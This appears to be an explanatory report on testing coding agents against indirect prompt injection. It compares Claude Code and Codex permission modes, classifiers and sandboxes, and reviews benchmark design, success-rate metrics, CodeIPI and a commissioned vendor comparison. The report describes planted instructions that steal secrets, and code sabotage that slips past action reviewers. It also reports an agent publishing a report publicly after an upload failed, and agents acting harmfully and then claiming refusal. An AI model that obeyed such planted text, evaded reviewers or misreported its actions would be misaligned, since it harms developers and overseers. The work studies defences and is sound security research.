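# Independent testing of coding agents against prompt injection: test design, benchmarks and comparison between vendors

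## Coding agents, injected instructions and permission modes

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and call other tools. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the agent works through it step by step, sometimes for hours unsupervised.

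Coding agents read many things their users did not write, such as bug reports, documentation, other people's code and web pages, and an attacker can plant instructions in any of them. An agent that follows these instructions may leak a password or run a malicious program on the developer's machine. Vendors test their own products for this weakness, and so do academic groups, security firms and individual researchers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test, which the company commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, in which far fewer attacks succeeded against Claude Code than against Codex. Interpreting such a result requires knowing how the two products work and which settings the tester chose.

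### The agent loop

The model itself only produces text. Everything else falls to the harness, which is the software around the model: its tools, system prompt, permission rules and sandbox. (The system prompt is the vendor's standing instructions to the model. A sandbox is an enclosure that limits which files and network addresses a running command can reach.)

A session runs as a loop. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model uses to decide its next step: the system prompt, the developer's request, any standing notes about the project and the record of the work so far. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request to do something such as open a file or run the project's tests. The harness checks the call against its permission rules and then runs it, refuses it, or refers it to a person or a second model. The harness adds the result, such as a file's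 contents, an error message or a web page, to the context, and the model reads the updated context before proposing another call. The loop ends when the model answers the developer without calling a tool.

### How planted text becomes an instruction

Conventional software keeps a program's instructions apart from the data it handles, but a language model processes both through the same neural pathway. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a survey of 78 studies, trace prompt injection to this lack of separation. The harness can label a passage as the content of a file, and training can teach the model to respect the label, but the separation then depends on the model's behaviour because no mechanism enforces it.

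Indirect prompt injection exploits this through instructions planted in content that the agent reads while working, as opposed to instructions typed by the user. The least capable attacker Maloyan and Namiot consider can open an issue (a bug report or request on a project's public page), propose a code change, write a comment in source code or publish a web page, but has no access to private repositories or the user's machine. Their survey also lists other places to hide instructions, including README files, the manifests that name a project's dependencies, the rules files that configure coding agents, and the descriptions that come with add-on tools. The attacker's goals they identify are data theft, insertion of malicious code, wider access, disruption and lasting access.

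Jailbreaking is a different problem from indirect injection, although the two are often reported together. In jailbreaking, the user is the attacker and tries to persuade the model to break its own rules, whereas in indirect injection the user is the victim and has made an innocent request. This helps the defender, who can treat any action that doesn't serve the request as suspect, whatever text prompted it.

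Agents also do damage with no attacker involved. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) separates these accidents from prompt injection and says that injection worries him more. The distinction matters for reading test results because a safeguard that catches accidents well may do worse against someone trying to get past it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, by OpenAI researchers Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), reports separate figures for "overeagerness" and prompt injection, probably for a similar reason.

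### The layers of defence, followed through one example

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a date-parsing bug in a small open-source program. Someone has planted an instruction in the repository's testing guide for automated tools to send the project's settings file to an outside website. The program and website are imaginary, and the settings file holds a dummy password. The agent opens the testing guide to learn how to reproduce the bug.

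In Claude Code's auto mode, the first defense to act is a probe on Anthropic's servers that scans tool results for attempts to hijack the agent. When the probe flags something, the harness adds a warning to the context ahead of the result, so the model reads the warning before the testing guide. Codex reduces exposure to malicious web content in a different way. By default, its search tool returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching them live. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, this lowers the risk from arbitrary live pages but does not make the results trustworthy. Because the index covers only web pages, it does not protect against a note inside the repository.

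The model's training is the next obstacle. Maloyan and Namiot describe the instruction hierarchy, a method that teaches a model to rank the system prompt above the user's instructions and both above anything a tool returns. A well-trained model would read the note, keep working on the date bug, and perhaps tell the developer about the note. Maloyan and Namiot judge that this training reduces attacks but does not eliminate them.

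If the model follows the note, it proposes a command that would upload the settings file. In Claude Code's auto mode, an action classifier reviews this command. The classifier is a model that allows or blocks the agent's proposed actions in place of the user. Its default rules block sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and a request to fix a date bug doesn't authorize doing so. The note also doesn't reach the classifier directly. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code strips tool results from its requests to the classifier, which receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls other than simple reads and searches, and the project's CLAUDE.md file.

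This has two qualifications. First, CLAUDE.md holds standing instructions for the agent and often sits in the repository, so an attacker who could alter that file would presumably reach the classifier too. Second, Anthropic's statement covers only requests that Claude Code itself sends. In versions newer than the one Trajectory Labs tested, Anthropic's servers can review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests.

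OpenAI took a different approach with Codex's equivalent, Auto-review. A separate reviewer agent makes the decision using a compact transcript that typically includes tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In the example, the transcript could show the reviewer that the idea of uploading the file came from a testing guide and not from the developer. But the reviewer would also receive the attacker's words, which might influence its decision. Withholding the text protects the classifier but removes evidence about where an action came from, so neither choice is obviously right.

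With user approval, the developer, rather than a classifier, decides whether to allow the proposed upload. How well this protects them depends on how carefully they review the request, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts.

The sandbox and its network limits come last, and they work without judging intent. On a developer's own computer, Codex by default denies network access to the commands it runs and lets them write only to the workspace (the project folder) and temporary directories. The upload would therefore fail or trigger a request for approval. In Codex's cloud version, OpenAI also removes configured secrets before the agent starts work, so a hijacked agent would have less to steal. OpenAI's network policy for its own staff allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

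Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands, which the user turns on separately from the permission mode. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default. The agent has to name the hosts that a command needs, and in auto mode the classifier reviews that list together with the command. Unless the user chooses the strict setting, the agent can retry a command outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission rules.

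Several of these layers would not have applied if the planted note had instead instructed the agent to weaken a line of the date-reading code. That edit would have stayed inside the working directory, where neither product's classifier reviews ordinary edits. Anthropic's classifier could still block the change when the agent commits or pushes it, since its rules then cover, for instance, code that would send secrets out when run. Only the model's own judgement or someone reading the finished code could catch subtler sabotage.

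Willison raises a harder case, in which an outside package's setup instructions lead the agent to install a second, malicious package. Every step looks like ordinary development work, and Willison cannot see how any version of auto mode would prevent it. A sandbox with no network access and no secrets inside would at least limit the damage. Willison similarly concludes that agents should run without access to data or tools that an attacker could use to do harm.

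### Permission modes in Claude Code

A permission mode is the setting that controls which actions run immediately, which ones software checks and which wait for the user. It therefore determines which of the layers above are active, so an attack success rate is almost meaningless without the mode. In the Trajectory Labs test, attacks on the same OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time in one mode and 5.83% in another.

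Claude Code's most cautious everyday setting is Manual mode, named `default` in configuration files. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists reading as the only action this mode allows without approval; edits, most shell commands and network requests need the user's consent. Among the other modes, one approves file edits automatically, one limits the agent to planning until the user accepts the plan, and one, meant for automated pipelines, refuses every call that would otherwise need approval.

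Auto mode replaces most prompts with the classifier. Each proposed action passes through a fixed sequence, and the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules come first. They can allow, forbid or demand a prompt for particular commands. On entering auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow rules so broad that they would permit arbitrary code, such as a rule that approves every Python command.
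2. Reads and edits inside the working directory then go ahead without review. Files that hold repository state or the agent's own configuration are an exception, since a change there could alter what later sessions may do.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the action stays blocked and the agent continues. Because a block rarely ends an attempt, testers need to follow the session to its end to score it accurately.

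Claude Code's unrestricted mode, bypassPermissions, lets actions run without approval. The few exceptions include explicit prompt rules and deletions aimed at critical folders such as the user's home directory. According to Anthropic's documentation, the mode offers "no protection against prompt injection" and should be used only in isolated environments such as containers. In the example of the planted note, the model's training would be the main protection for the settings file, unless the user had added a sandbox or a container.

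When auto mode launched, developers had to enable it with a command, as described in Anthropic's post *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August, with Enterprise customers and API users to follow. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode on every plan, although organisations can turn it off and scripted runs start in Manual. In a 22 October update to the announcement, Anthropic added that most of its Claude apps would also begin starting new sessions in auto mode the following week for Pro, Max and Team customers.

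### Permission modes in Codex

Codex's permission modes combine separate settings, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives the combinations. The sandbox setting determines what commands can technically reach. The sandbox can be read-only, limited to the workspace, or turned off. The approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing that boundary, and another setting determines whether the user or the reviewer agent reviews the request.

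In its standard mode, Codex works freely inside the workspace and asks the user before it goes online or edits files elsewhere. OpenAI's *权限* (Chinese for "permissions") calls this mode Ask for approval and recommends it as the starting point for most tasks. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in late April 2026, keeps the same sandbox and approval policy and changes only who reviews the approval requests. Full Access removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, and switches web search from OpenAI's index to live pages.

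Auto-review therefore checks only a small share of the agent's actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and did not go to review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After those denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask in three. Three consecutive denials, or ten among the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn.

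Codex requires approval for some calls to outside tools based partly on the tools' own labels. It always requires approval when the labels mark an action as destructive, and it can require approval when they mark an action as having side effects. Testers who supply custom tools may therefore change how often the reviewer steps in, depending on whether they include such labels.

| Mode | Runs without review | Who reviews the rest |
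|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Reads | The user |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Reads and most edits in the working directory | Action classifier |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Almost everything | Nobody |
| Codex, Ask for approval | Reads, edits and routine commands inside the sandbox | The user |
| Codex, Auto-review | The same as Ask for approval | Reviewer agent |
| Codex, Full Access | Everything | Nobody |

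Claude Code's Auto mode and Codex's Auto-review are only roughly alike, though comparisons between vendors will tend to pair them. When a shell command alters files within the project, Claude Code normally sends it to the classifier, while Codex normally runs it without review and relies on the sandbox to contain it. Codex's containment is stricter by default, but Claude Code reviews more of the actions taken within its limits.

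These settings also change quickly. OpenAI's documentation from the spring of 2026 lists an approval policy called `untrusted`, under which Codex asks before running any command outside a known-safe set. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had retired this policy by the end of August. A test result therefore applies to the version and settings that the tester used, and may no longer hold once either changes.

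### What "third-party" means

A third-party test is one run by someone other than the product's vendor, though the vendor may still have paid for it, chosen the question or decided whether to publish the results. Trajectory Labs is a third party in this sense, and Anthropic was its client. Anthropic's announcement calls the work "independent" in one place and says in another that the company commissioned it. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader who saw only the first would get the wrong impression.

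A vendor that pays for a test may influence it without changing any scores. It can decide which rival products to include, in which modes and when, and it may be free to keep an unwelcome result private. As a precaution, Trajectory Labs used attacks that Anthropic had not seen, which prevents a vendor from tuning its product to the test. Choices about rivals, settings and publication need other remedies, such as publishing the method or having someone else repeat the test.

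Commissioned testing can also be meant to fix a product's weaknesses. In a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked the auto mode classifier and handed over successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen the product. Apollo then tested again with attacks it had kept back. This kind of exercise is better evidence of whether one product improved than of how it compares with another.

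Researchers independent of the vendor choose their own targets and publish what they like. But they may not be able to afford many repeated runs on the most expensive models, their results may describe a version that the vendor has since replaced, and a dramatic successful attack attracts more attention than a failed one. Some outside assessments contain no new testing. Maloyan and Namiot, for example, grade several coding agents by vulnerability using evidence from earlier studies, which they did not replicate. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results before he will believe that Anthropic has solved the problem.

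## How testers build and score an injection test

The kind of independent confirmation Willison wants has to come from many runs of prepared test cases, which testers call scenarios. Each scenario combines a user task, an environment, a place for the injected text and a harmful goal. In the imaginary date-parsing example, the task is to fix the bug, the environment is the small repository with its dummy password, the injected text sits in the testing guide, and the harmful goal is to send the settings file to an outside website. The tester must also decide what the attacker knows, who writes the injected text, how often to run the scenario and what counts as success. Any of these decisions can change the final percentage a lot.

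### Setting up the scenario

Testers use a threat model to define what the attacker controls and knows. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. Competitors controlled one fixed portion of a single email, file or web page, but they could read the whole conversation before it and knew which action they had to trigger. By contrast, someone who plants a note in a public repository usually cannot see the victim's session. The researchers therefore treat the competitors' success rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks.

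The task and environment should resemble real work. For the competition's 15 coding scenarios, the organisers cloned open-source repositories, imitated code review on GitHub and began each case with a conversation adapted from real coding sessions. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) went further and gave an agent called OpenClaw a real server with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts, all under the researchers' control. A live setup can show whether a message arrived, but it is hard to restore exactly for the next run. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated copies of services such as Google Workspace and PayPal, which can be reset to the same state each time.

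The injected text has to be somewhere an attacker could plausibly write and the agent will read. Dziemian and colleagues made sure the agent read it by putting it in the last piece of outside content in the prepared conversation. Letting the agent explore a repository on its own is more realistic, but some runs end without the agent opening the file that contains the injection, and the tester has to decide whether to count them.

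The harmful goal needs to be something the user would plainly not want, and it should leave a trace the tester can check. The competition's organisers also kept the goals close to the agent's work. For example, if the agent was fixing a bug, they might direct it to insert a backdoor into the same code. The model would probably recognise an unrelated goal as foreign more easily, which would make the agent look safer than it is.

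### Four sources of attack text

The simplest source of injected text is a fixed template, which the tester writes in advance and reuses across scenarios. Templates take little effort, and their wording stays the same across models and from year to year. However, they measure resistance only to known attacks, and they can make a test look more varied than it is. Zhao and colleagues have 169 cases, 150 of which combine ten templates with five goals and three channels. A model that had learned to recognise one template could pass 15 of them. Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report on a model's testing that accompanies its release), warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

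A tester can instead develop attacks against one model, the source model, and reuse the successful ones unchanged on others. These transferred attacks measure how far the source model's weaknesses extend to the other models. They suit comparisons because every target receives the same text, but the source model is at a disadvantage because the attackers tailored the text to it. For example, in Anthropic's tests of browser agents, professional attackers working against Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in 80.41% of the test environments, while the same attacks succeeded in only 0.68% of them against the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cautions in the Mythos Preview system card that attacks made for the older model may miss weaknesses specific to the new one.

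How well attacks transfer also depends on the strength of the source model. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from the competition, the 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest, never worked on Opus 4.5. A low success rate for transferred attacks can therefore result from a robust target or from a source model that was too weak.

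An attacker revises an adaptive attack based on how the tested system responds. This measures what a persistent attacker could achieve against that system in a given number of tries. It is usually a harder test than a fixed set of attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had looked strong against fixed templates let through as many as 50% of adaptive attacks. Because each product faces different text, a comparison is fair only if the attacker is equally skilled and has the same budget against each one. Software can do the revising, as with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan sells and Anthropic uses in its own testing.

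Human competitors also adapt, and they try attacks that no automated program includes. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), people consistently outperform automated methods in tests of leading models. Human attacks are harder to standardise, however. The Gray Swan competition offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 464 participants, who could switch freely between models and scenarios. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order so that no model would attract extra attention, but a small number of skilled participants still had an outsized influence on the results. A competition's results therefore depend on who takes part and how much effort they choose to make.

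Gray Swan has since made the competition a recurring event. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026 and describes a three-week public bug bounty (a contest that pays for reported flaws) aimed at production agent harnesses. Targeting production harnesses is a useful change for coding agents because attackers then test the product's permission rules and sandbox as well as the model.

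### The attack success rate

Almost every test reports an attack success rate, or ASR:

**ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts**

The numerator and denominator both need a definition. In an invented example, a tester runs the date-parsing scenario 50 times. In ten runs the agent fixes the bug without opening the testing guide. In 25 it reads the planted note and ignores it. In the other 15 it proposes a command that would upload the settings file. An action classifier blocks seven of those commands and lets the other eight run. The sandbox's network limits stop five of the eight uploads, and the other three deliver the dummy password to the outside website.

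| What counts as success | Successful runs | ASR over all 50 runs | ASR over the 40 runs in which the agent read the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent attempted the upload | 15 | 30% | 37.5% |
| The upload command ran | 8 | 16% | 20% |
| The password reached the website | 3 | 6% | 7.5% |

The same 50 runs can therefore produce figures from 6% to 37.5%, depending on what is counted. Counting attempts mostly measures the model, and is a fair guide to what would happen if the user switched off the other protections. Counting commands that ran adds the effect of the classifier, and counting delivered passwords measures the whole product in that particular environment. The count of delivered passwords can also be low because of an accident in the setup. For example, if the tester's website had been offline all day, the harm rate would have been zero.

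Zhao and colleagues add a safeguard against the opposite mistake, which is to blame the attacker for something the agent would have done anyway. They give each run two marks, each either 0 or 1, and multiply them:

**Success = A × M**

*A* is 1 if the injected text affected what the agent did, and *M* is 1 if the attacker's goal was achieved. If the agent had uploaded the settings file by mistake, without having read the note, *M* would be 1 but *A* would be 0, and the run would not count as a successful injection.

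The choice of denominator can matter just as much. In the Gray Swan competition, people could try an attack as often as they liked and ask for a verdict only when they thought it had worked. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 tries, 67,634 requests for a verdict and 8,648 successes. They divided successes by all tries to get a success rate of 3.2%, but dividing by requests would have given 12.8%.

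Testers also have to repeat their runs, because a model can respond differently to the same text on another occasion. Many of the competition's winning attacks failed when the organisers replayed them against the very model they had beaten. Some testers therefore report the average over single attempts, while others report how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be:

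**1 − (1 − p)^k**

Real scenarios are less uniform than this. In a browser test in the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic gave the attacker ten attempts in each of 389 scenarios. Against the older Opus 4.5, without extended thinking or added safeguards, 5.06% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula would predict at least one success in about 40% of scenarios, but the actual share was 16.2%. The attacks must have succeeded repeatedly in some scenarios and never in most. Readers can see this pattern only if the tester reports both figures.

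News reports often give a rate of this kind without the details. For instance, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites a fall from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 in a Gray Swan test. Those are rates after 15 attempts, so they aren't comparable to single-attempt rates from elsewhere.

### Companion measures

An agent that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless. Testers therefore also measure how often the agent finishes the user's task while under attack, and how often it finishes the same kind of task without an attack. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports these measures as "utility under attack" and "benign utility", alongside ASR. A defence that abandons any task containing suspicious text would score badly on utility under attack but well on benign utility.

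Testers need to count false alarms on clean tasks separately. When Zhao and colleagues tested a defence that filters incoming text and checks tool calls, it interrupted 1.00% of 899 calls during harmless work. At that rate, a developer would meet several interruptions in a long coding session, which can involve hundreds of calls. A false alarm rate per task would show more directly how much the defence disrupts the user's work.

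The third companion measure is whether the agent warned the user. An agent that ignores a planted note without mentioning it leaves the note in place for the next agent, whereas a warning lets the developer remove it. Some tests credit the agent for a warning. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack succeeds only if it triggers the harmful action and also keeps any sign of it out of the agent's final reply. If the agent in the invented example had disclosed one of its three completed uploads in that reply, the run would not count and the harm rate would drop from 6% to 4%, even though the password had still been stolen. Rates from this competition therefore tend to be lower than those from a test that counts every harmful action.

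### CodeIPI as a worked example

*CodeIPI* is a small test that anyone can run. It is part of Inspect Evals, an open collection of evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute. Of its 45 samples, 35 pair a bug-fixing task with an injection and ten contain no injection. The injected text is in the bug report, code comments or the README (ten samples each), or in a configuration file (five). The attacker wants the agent to leak data in 15 samples, run a command in ten, and make a change that lasts beyond the session in ten.

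The agent works in an isolated container that has Python and the usual development tools but no network connection. It uses a simple generic harness with two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python. The results therefore measure the model and show little about Claude Code's classifier or Codex's sandbox. By default, a prompt warns the model about injections, but testers can switch this warning off to measure the model's unaided resistance.

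Each type of goal has its own check. To detect data leaks, the designers planted canaries, which are made-up secrets that exist only to be recognisable, and the scorer searches for them in the agent's messages and tool activity. To detect commands, the scorer searches the record of tool calls for a unique marker contained in each injection. To detect lasting changes, it takes a digital fingerprint of every file before the run and compares it with the files afterwards. A separate model judges whether the agent told the user about the injection.

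Because the container is offline, no secret can actually leave it. An attempted leak still counts against the agent, so in terms of the invented example CodeIPI measures attempts rather than harm. A sample is correct only if the agent resisted the injection and also fixed the bug. Inspect Evals published percentages for five models in April 2026, which correspond to these counts:

| Model | Injections resisted (of 35) | Tasks completed (of 45) | Fully correct (of 45) |
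|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24 | 45 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 45 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 33 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 41 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 | 20 | 18 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini resisted injections equally often, but GPT-4o mini completed fewer than half of its tasks, which the attack success rate (ASR) alone would not show. Some of the smaller model's apparent resistance may be inability, since a model that cannot complete the user's task may also be unable to complete the attacker's.

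The order of the top two models depends on the measure. GPT-4.1 resisted three more injections than Sonnet 4.6, while Sonnet 4.6 had one more fully correct sample. Inspect Evals interprets this as a difference in what the two vendors optimise for, but so few samples are weak evidence for that. The 95% confidence intervals for resistance overlap widely, running from roughly 74% to 95% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 85% to 99% for GPT-4.1. Trajectory Labs' test has 72 scenarios, about twice as many as CodeIPI's injected samples.

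The clearest finding is that resistance depended on where the injection was placed. Sonnet 4 resisted all ten injections in README files but only five of ten in bug reports and four of ten in code comments. According to the CodeIPI page, an agent has to read text close to its task more carefully, which makes instructions there harder to disregard. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models, the agent flagged an injection in only one of 140 attacked samples. No model refused a clean task, but a test with ten clean samples can reveal such refusals only if they are fairly common.

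Five days after publishing these results, the maintainers fixed the check for leaked data so that it also searches what tools return. The earlier version could have missed some leaks, so the table may overstate resistance. The stricter check could also report a leak where there was none, because an agent that listed the system's settings while debugging could bring up a canary without sending it anywhere.

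### Program checks, model judges and grading errors

Most of CodeIPI's checks are programs that look for evidence of particular actions. Chen and colleagues also inspect the state of the environment after each run, for example to see whether an unauthorised payment went through. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's development kits frequently carried out the harmful action and then refused it, so a judge that read only the final reply would have recorded a successful refusal.

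However, a program detects only what its author thought to look for. If the scorer for the date-parsing scenario checked only one web address, it would miss a password that the agent had posted in a public bug report. A program also cannot easily detect whether a reply misleads the user, so testers use a language model to judge this, although the model makes errors too. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the action and a model to score the agent's reply from 0 to 10, with a pass mark of 7. They based the pass mark on experience in earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different mark would have produced somewhat different success rates.

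Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5.3 as their judge. Where a successful attack would leave a concrete result, they also checked sent emails, transaction records and security settings. This second check is valuable because one of the agents under test ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, which is closely related to the judge and might make the same mistakes.

In Anthropic's browser test of Opus 4.5, a smaller Claude model decided whether each attack had worked. Anthropic reported that this judge caught nearly every real success but sometimes counted a failed attack as a success, so the published rates were probably too high. In the Opus 4.6 test, a program in the test environment decided instead. Anthropic also cut the attacker's attempts per environment from 100 to ten, so any difference between the rates in the two reports partly reflects the changes in method.

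Scoring errors can go unnoticed even in a widely used benchmark. Gray Swan built the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). It selected attacks that had worked on several models, and reports how often an attacker succeeds within one, ten and 100 attempts. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic discloses that it and Gray Swan "identified and corrected grading issues in the benchmark", so scores may differ from those in earlier cards. The earlier Opus 4.6 card included the same note. Neither card describes the errors or how much they had changed the scores.

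This leaves older results in doubt. Anthropic used ART in the Opus 4.5 system card, before the correction, to show that its model resisted indirect injection better than its most capable competitors. That lead may well hold under the new grading, but outsiders can do little to check, because Gray Swan keeps most of the benchmark private so that vendors cannot train their models on it. Even Anthropic cannot see the scenarios or its own models' responses. When Opus 4.6 was more vulnerable with extended thinking than without it (21.7% against 14.8% within 100 attempts), the company could not examine the runs to learn why.

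## The Trajectory Labs comparison of Claude Code and Codex

Outsiders cannot inspect the scenarios in the Trajectory Labs test either. Nearly everything public about the test comes from a few paragraphs, a chart and a footnote in Anthropic's announcement of 7 August 2026. The test still deserves close attention because one outside firm ran the same attacks against two vendors' coding agents with their permission modes active, whereas a benchmark such as CodeIPI tests models in a generic harness.

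*AI Red Teamer*, a job advertisement from Trajectory Labs, describes the firm as a security startup that attacks leading AI companies' products to find weaknesses and builds simulated environments in which those companies train their models. Another advertisement, on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, seeks someone in Berkeley, California, to lead the design of the firm's prompt injection tests. Anthropic names its tester as Trajectory Labs, PBC, presumably the same firm. If so, the tester's customers are the companies whose products it attacks. This is common in security testing, but it is another reason to want the underlying data.

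### Scenarios, attacks and versions

Trajectory Labs tested each combination of model and permission mode on 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios withheld from Anthropic. It ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per combination. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have led to an irreversible action that could harm the user. Anthropic's examples are theft of sensitive data, financial fraud and credential phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password). An upload that the classifier blocked presumably didn't count, so the published rates correspond more closely to the "command ran" row of the date-parsing example than to the row for attempts.

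The attackers optimised their text against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that does not appear in the results. Every model in the results therefore faced only transferred attacks, not adaptive ones. Using a Claude model as the source may have biased the comparison in either direction. Reflection similarly urges caution about cross-model comparisons in its own Gray Swan results, because Gray Swan had trained that attacker against Claude models.

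Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code v2.1.205 and Codex v0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. Anthropic released Opus 5, one of the three Claude models in the results, a week later, so Trajectory Labs must either have had early access to the model or have run that part of the test later with the older harness. Anthropic gives no dates for the runs. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before the announcement, so the Codex figures were already out of date in that respect when Anthropic published them. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the new version could change the results.

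The two vendors' models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran at "max", which Anthropic says was meant to show the model at its highest level of reasoning, and the Claude models ran at "high". More reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from injection, so the higher setting may not have helped OpenAI's model. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports that extended thinking lowered the success rate of coding attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised the success rate of browser attacks from 17.8% to 31.5%. Without results for GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower setting, it is hard to know whether "max" made it more or less vulnerable.

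Trajectory Labs connected both agents to the browser through its own integration, a thin layer of MCP tools over ordinary Chrome functions such as opening a page. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a widely used standard for connecting outside tools to an agent. Using the same integration for both products removed one difference that might have confused the comparison, but it meant that the test did not cover Anthropic's and OpenAI's own Chrome extensions, which have built-in safeguards. For this reason, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as a measurement of the underlying model and not of every safeguard that a deployment might have.

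That description fits the unrestricted modes well, but the figures for auto mode and Auto-review also include any effect of the classifier or the reviewer agent. The Codex reviewer's effect may have depended on how Trajectory Labs labelled its browser tools, and Anthropic does not mention the labelling. By default, Codex protects against the open web with the search index and a block on network access for commands. These protections would probably have done little here, because the browser was a separate tool with its own connection.

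### How much of the test resembled coding

Trajectory Labs tested coding agents, but the tasks may have had little to do with code. Anthropic divides them into tasks where tools return text and tasks where the agent operates a browser through screenshots, but doesn't describe any individual task. The text could be a README file, but it could equally be an email or a bank statement. Fraud and phishing are goals one would expect in attacks on an assistant that shops, pays bills or answers mail.

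Other testers separate these kinds of work. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues had 15 coding scenarios, 18 that gave the agent tools for areas such as online shopping, healthcare, finance and home automation, and eight in which the agent used a graphical interface with mouse and keyboard. Judging by Anthropic's short description, the Trajectory Labs scenarios seem more like the shopping and interface cases than the coding ones, though some of the text tasks may well have involved code.

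Part of the result should still carry over to coding. Developers send coding agents to the web to read documentation or test a site they are building, and an attacker trying to steal a password can plant the same request on a web page or in a bug report. If a model has learned to treat text from tools as information rather than instructions, that probably helps in coding too.

Sabotage of the code itself can escape both products' classifiers, which don't review ordinary edits in the working directory. A harmful edit also fits poorly with a definition of success based on irreversible actions, because a developer who notices it can undo it. Anthropic's list of goals gives only examples, so the 72 scenarios may include some sabotage. If they include little or none, the zero for Claude Code leaves out one of the attacks that its permission system is least able to stop.

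The mix of tasks also affects the Codex percentages. According to the caption of Anthropic's chart, OpenAI models showed higher attack success rates on browser tasks, which most likely means higher than on text tasks. To take an invented example, if half of the scenarios used the browser, and attacks succeeded 10% of the time there and 1.67% of the time on text, the overall rate would be the published 5.83%. If browser tasks made up only a quarter of the test, the same product facing the same kinds of attack would score 3.75%. For a developer who never gives Codex a browser, the text figure is much more relevant than the average.

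### The results

| Product and permission mode | Model | Published ASR | Likely count (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | Average of Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% | About 2 of 2,160 |
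| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Anthropic's text gives only percentages for the last three rows, so the counts are reconstructed from them. The two Codex counts are nearly certain, because no other whole number out of 720 rounds to 5.83% or to 19.03%. The count for bypassPermissions is less certain, because Anthropic refers to "our latest models" without listing them. Two successes in 2,160 attempts (0.093%) would match the reported 0.09% if three models had 720 attempts each. With one, two, four or five models, no whole number of successes would give a rate that rounds to 0.09%. Both successes may have been against the same model.

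Anthropic emphasises that attacks succeeded more often against Codex with its reviewer than against Claude without one. But almost no attacks succeeded against Claude without a reviewer, so this test can hardly measure how much protection auto mode's classifier adds.

### Upper bounds after zero successes

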